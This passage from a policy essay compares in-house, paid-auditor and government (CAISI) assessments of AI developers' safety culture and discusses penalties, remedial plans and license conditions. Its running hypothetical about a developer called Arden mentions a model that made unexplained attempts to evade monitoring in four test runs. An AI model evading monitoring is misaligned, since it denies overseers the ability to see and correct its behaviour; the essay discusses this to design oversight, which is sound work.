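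| Independence | None | Weakened by the hope of repeat business | Free of fees, but open to political pressure |
| Access | Complete, though staff may not confide in their managers | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law allows, or the company permits |
| Speed | Days | Weeks | Months, unless assessors already work on site |

The US government already has an office that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models with the safeguards removed, according to The Next Web. OpenAI has argued that the federal government has resources no company can match, including classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons. These would help an assessor judge whether a model could assist an attack, but not whether a manager had pressed a tester to approve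 a launch.

A shortage of technical experts is less of a problem for assessing a company's culture than for testing its models. Tech Policy Press warned that real enforcement will be lacking if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies that build them. But an assessor can investigate retaliation, or compare the tests a company planned with those it completed, without running a model. One AI researcher on the team could explain the technical disputes to colleagues who know how to interview people.

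CAISI's recent history shows how politics can affect a government assessor. The White House pushed out the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, as The Next Web also reported. Tech Policy Press noted that the center calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" within the government, which is an awkward role for an inspector. In August, Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared the government, which had kept its rules for evaluating models private, was quietly deciding which companies got a head start. A company that received a poor culture rating under secret criteria could reasonably suspect similar favoritism.

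Paid auditors, by contrast, are more exposed to pressure from their clients than from politicians. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for firms that audit American companies' accounts. These safeguards would help, but few could be in place by the end of December, the deadline for the accord's six signatories to hire their auditors.

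An assessor's access depends more on the law than on who the assessor is. By May 2026, CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but these agreements are voluntary. A private auditor with a legal right to interview staff could learn more about culture than a government office without one. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Congress in June to require independent tests of powerful models and to let the government block dangerous releases. A law that required only model tests would not give anyone the right to interview developers' staff.

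The most promising arrangement would combine the three designs. The developer would survey its staff every quarter and give the regulator the full results. Every year or after a major change, an auditor chosen by the regulator and paid by the developer would carry out a deeper assessment. A small government team would read the auditor's interview notes, as the NRC does with its licensees' assessors, and visit the developer when it found inconsistencies. The regulator could start without hiring dozens of specialists, and the developer could not choose its own auditor. The main drawback is that the regulator would be responsible for a bad choice of auditor and might be slow to admit the mistake.

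### What a finding could lead to

Existing laws give findings about a developer's safety culture little direct effect. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework. If Arden's framework promised that staff outside the product team would investigate every attempt to evade monitoring, ignoring the four runs could be a violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to leave such promises out of their frameworks. A legislature could prevent that by requiring every framework to cover who may stop a release, how staff raise concerns and who investigates unexplained test results.

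A regulator with broader powers could match the consequence to the strength of the evidence.

Closer inspection requires the least proof. Several worrying indicators would be enough to justify it, because a mistaken inspection takes up a few days of the company's staff time. False alarms may be at least as common at AI developers as they were at American nuclear plants.

The regulator should require a remedial plan only when different kinds of evidence show the same specific weakness and the company has had a chance to reply. The regulator would identify the problem and set the deadline, leaving the company to choose how to fix it. Australia's bank regulator used this approach with Commonwealth Bank, but an AI developer would need shorter deadlines.

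**License conditions** would constrain the company most, but they would require a new law in the United States, where no frontier developer needs a license to train or release a model. They are justified when a company has failed to carry out a plan or has punished people for raising concerns. The conditions should govern conduct, because a court can't tell whether a company has become more curious. For example, if a model made an unexplained attempt to evade monitoring, a regulator could forbid Arden to release it until someone who doesn't report to the product team had investigated the attempt and recorded the result. Arden's managers could comply without changing their attitudes, but the next time a tester reported four strange runs, they would be investigated before the launch.
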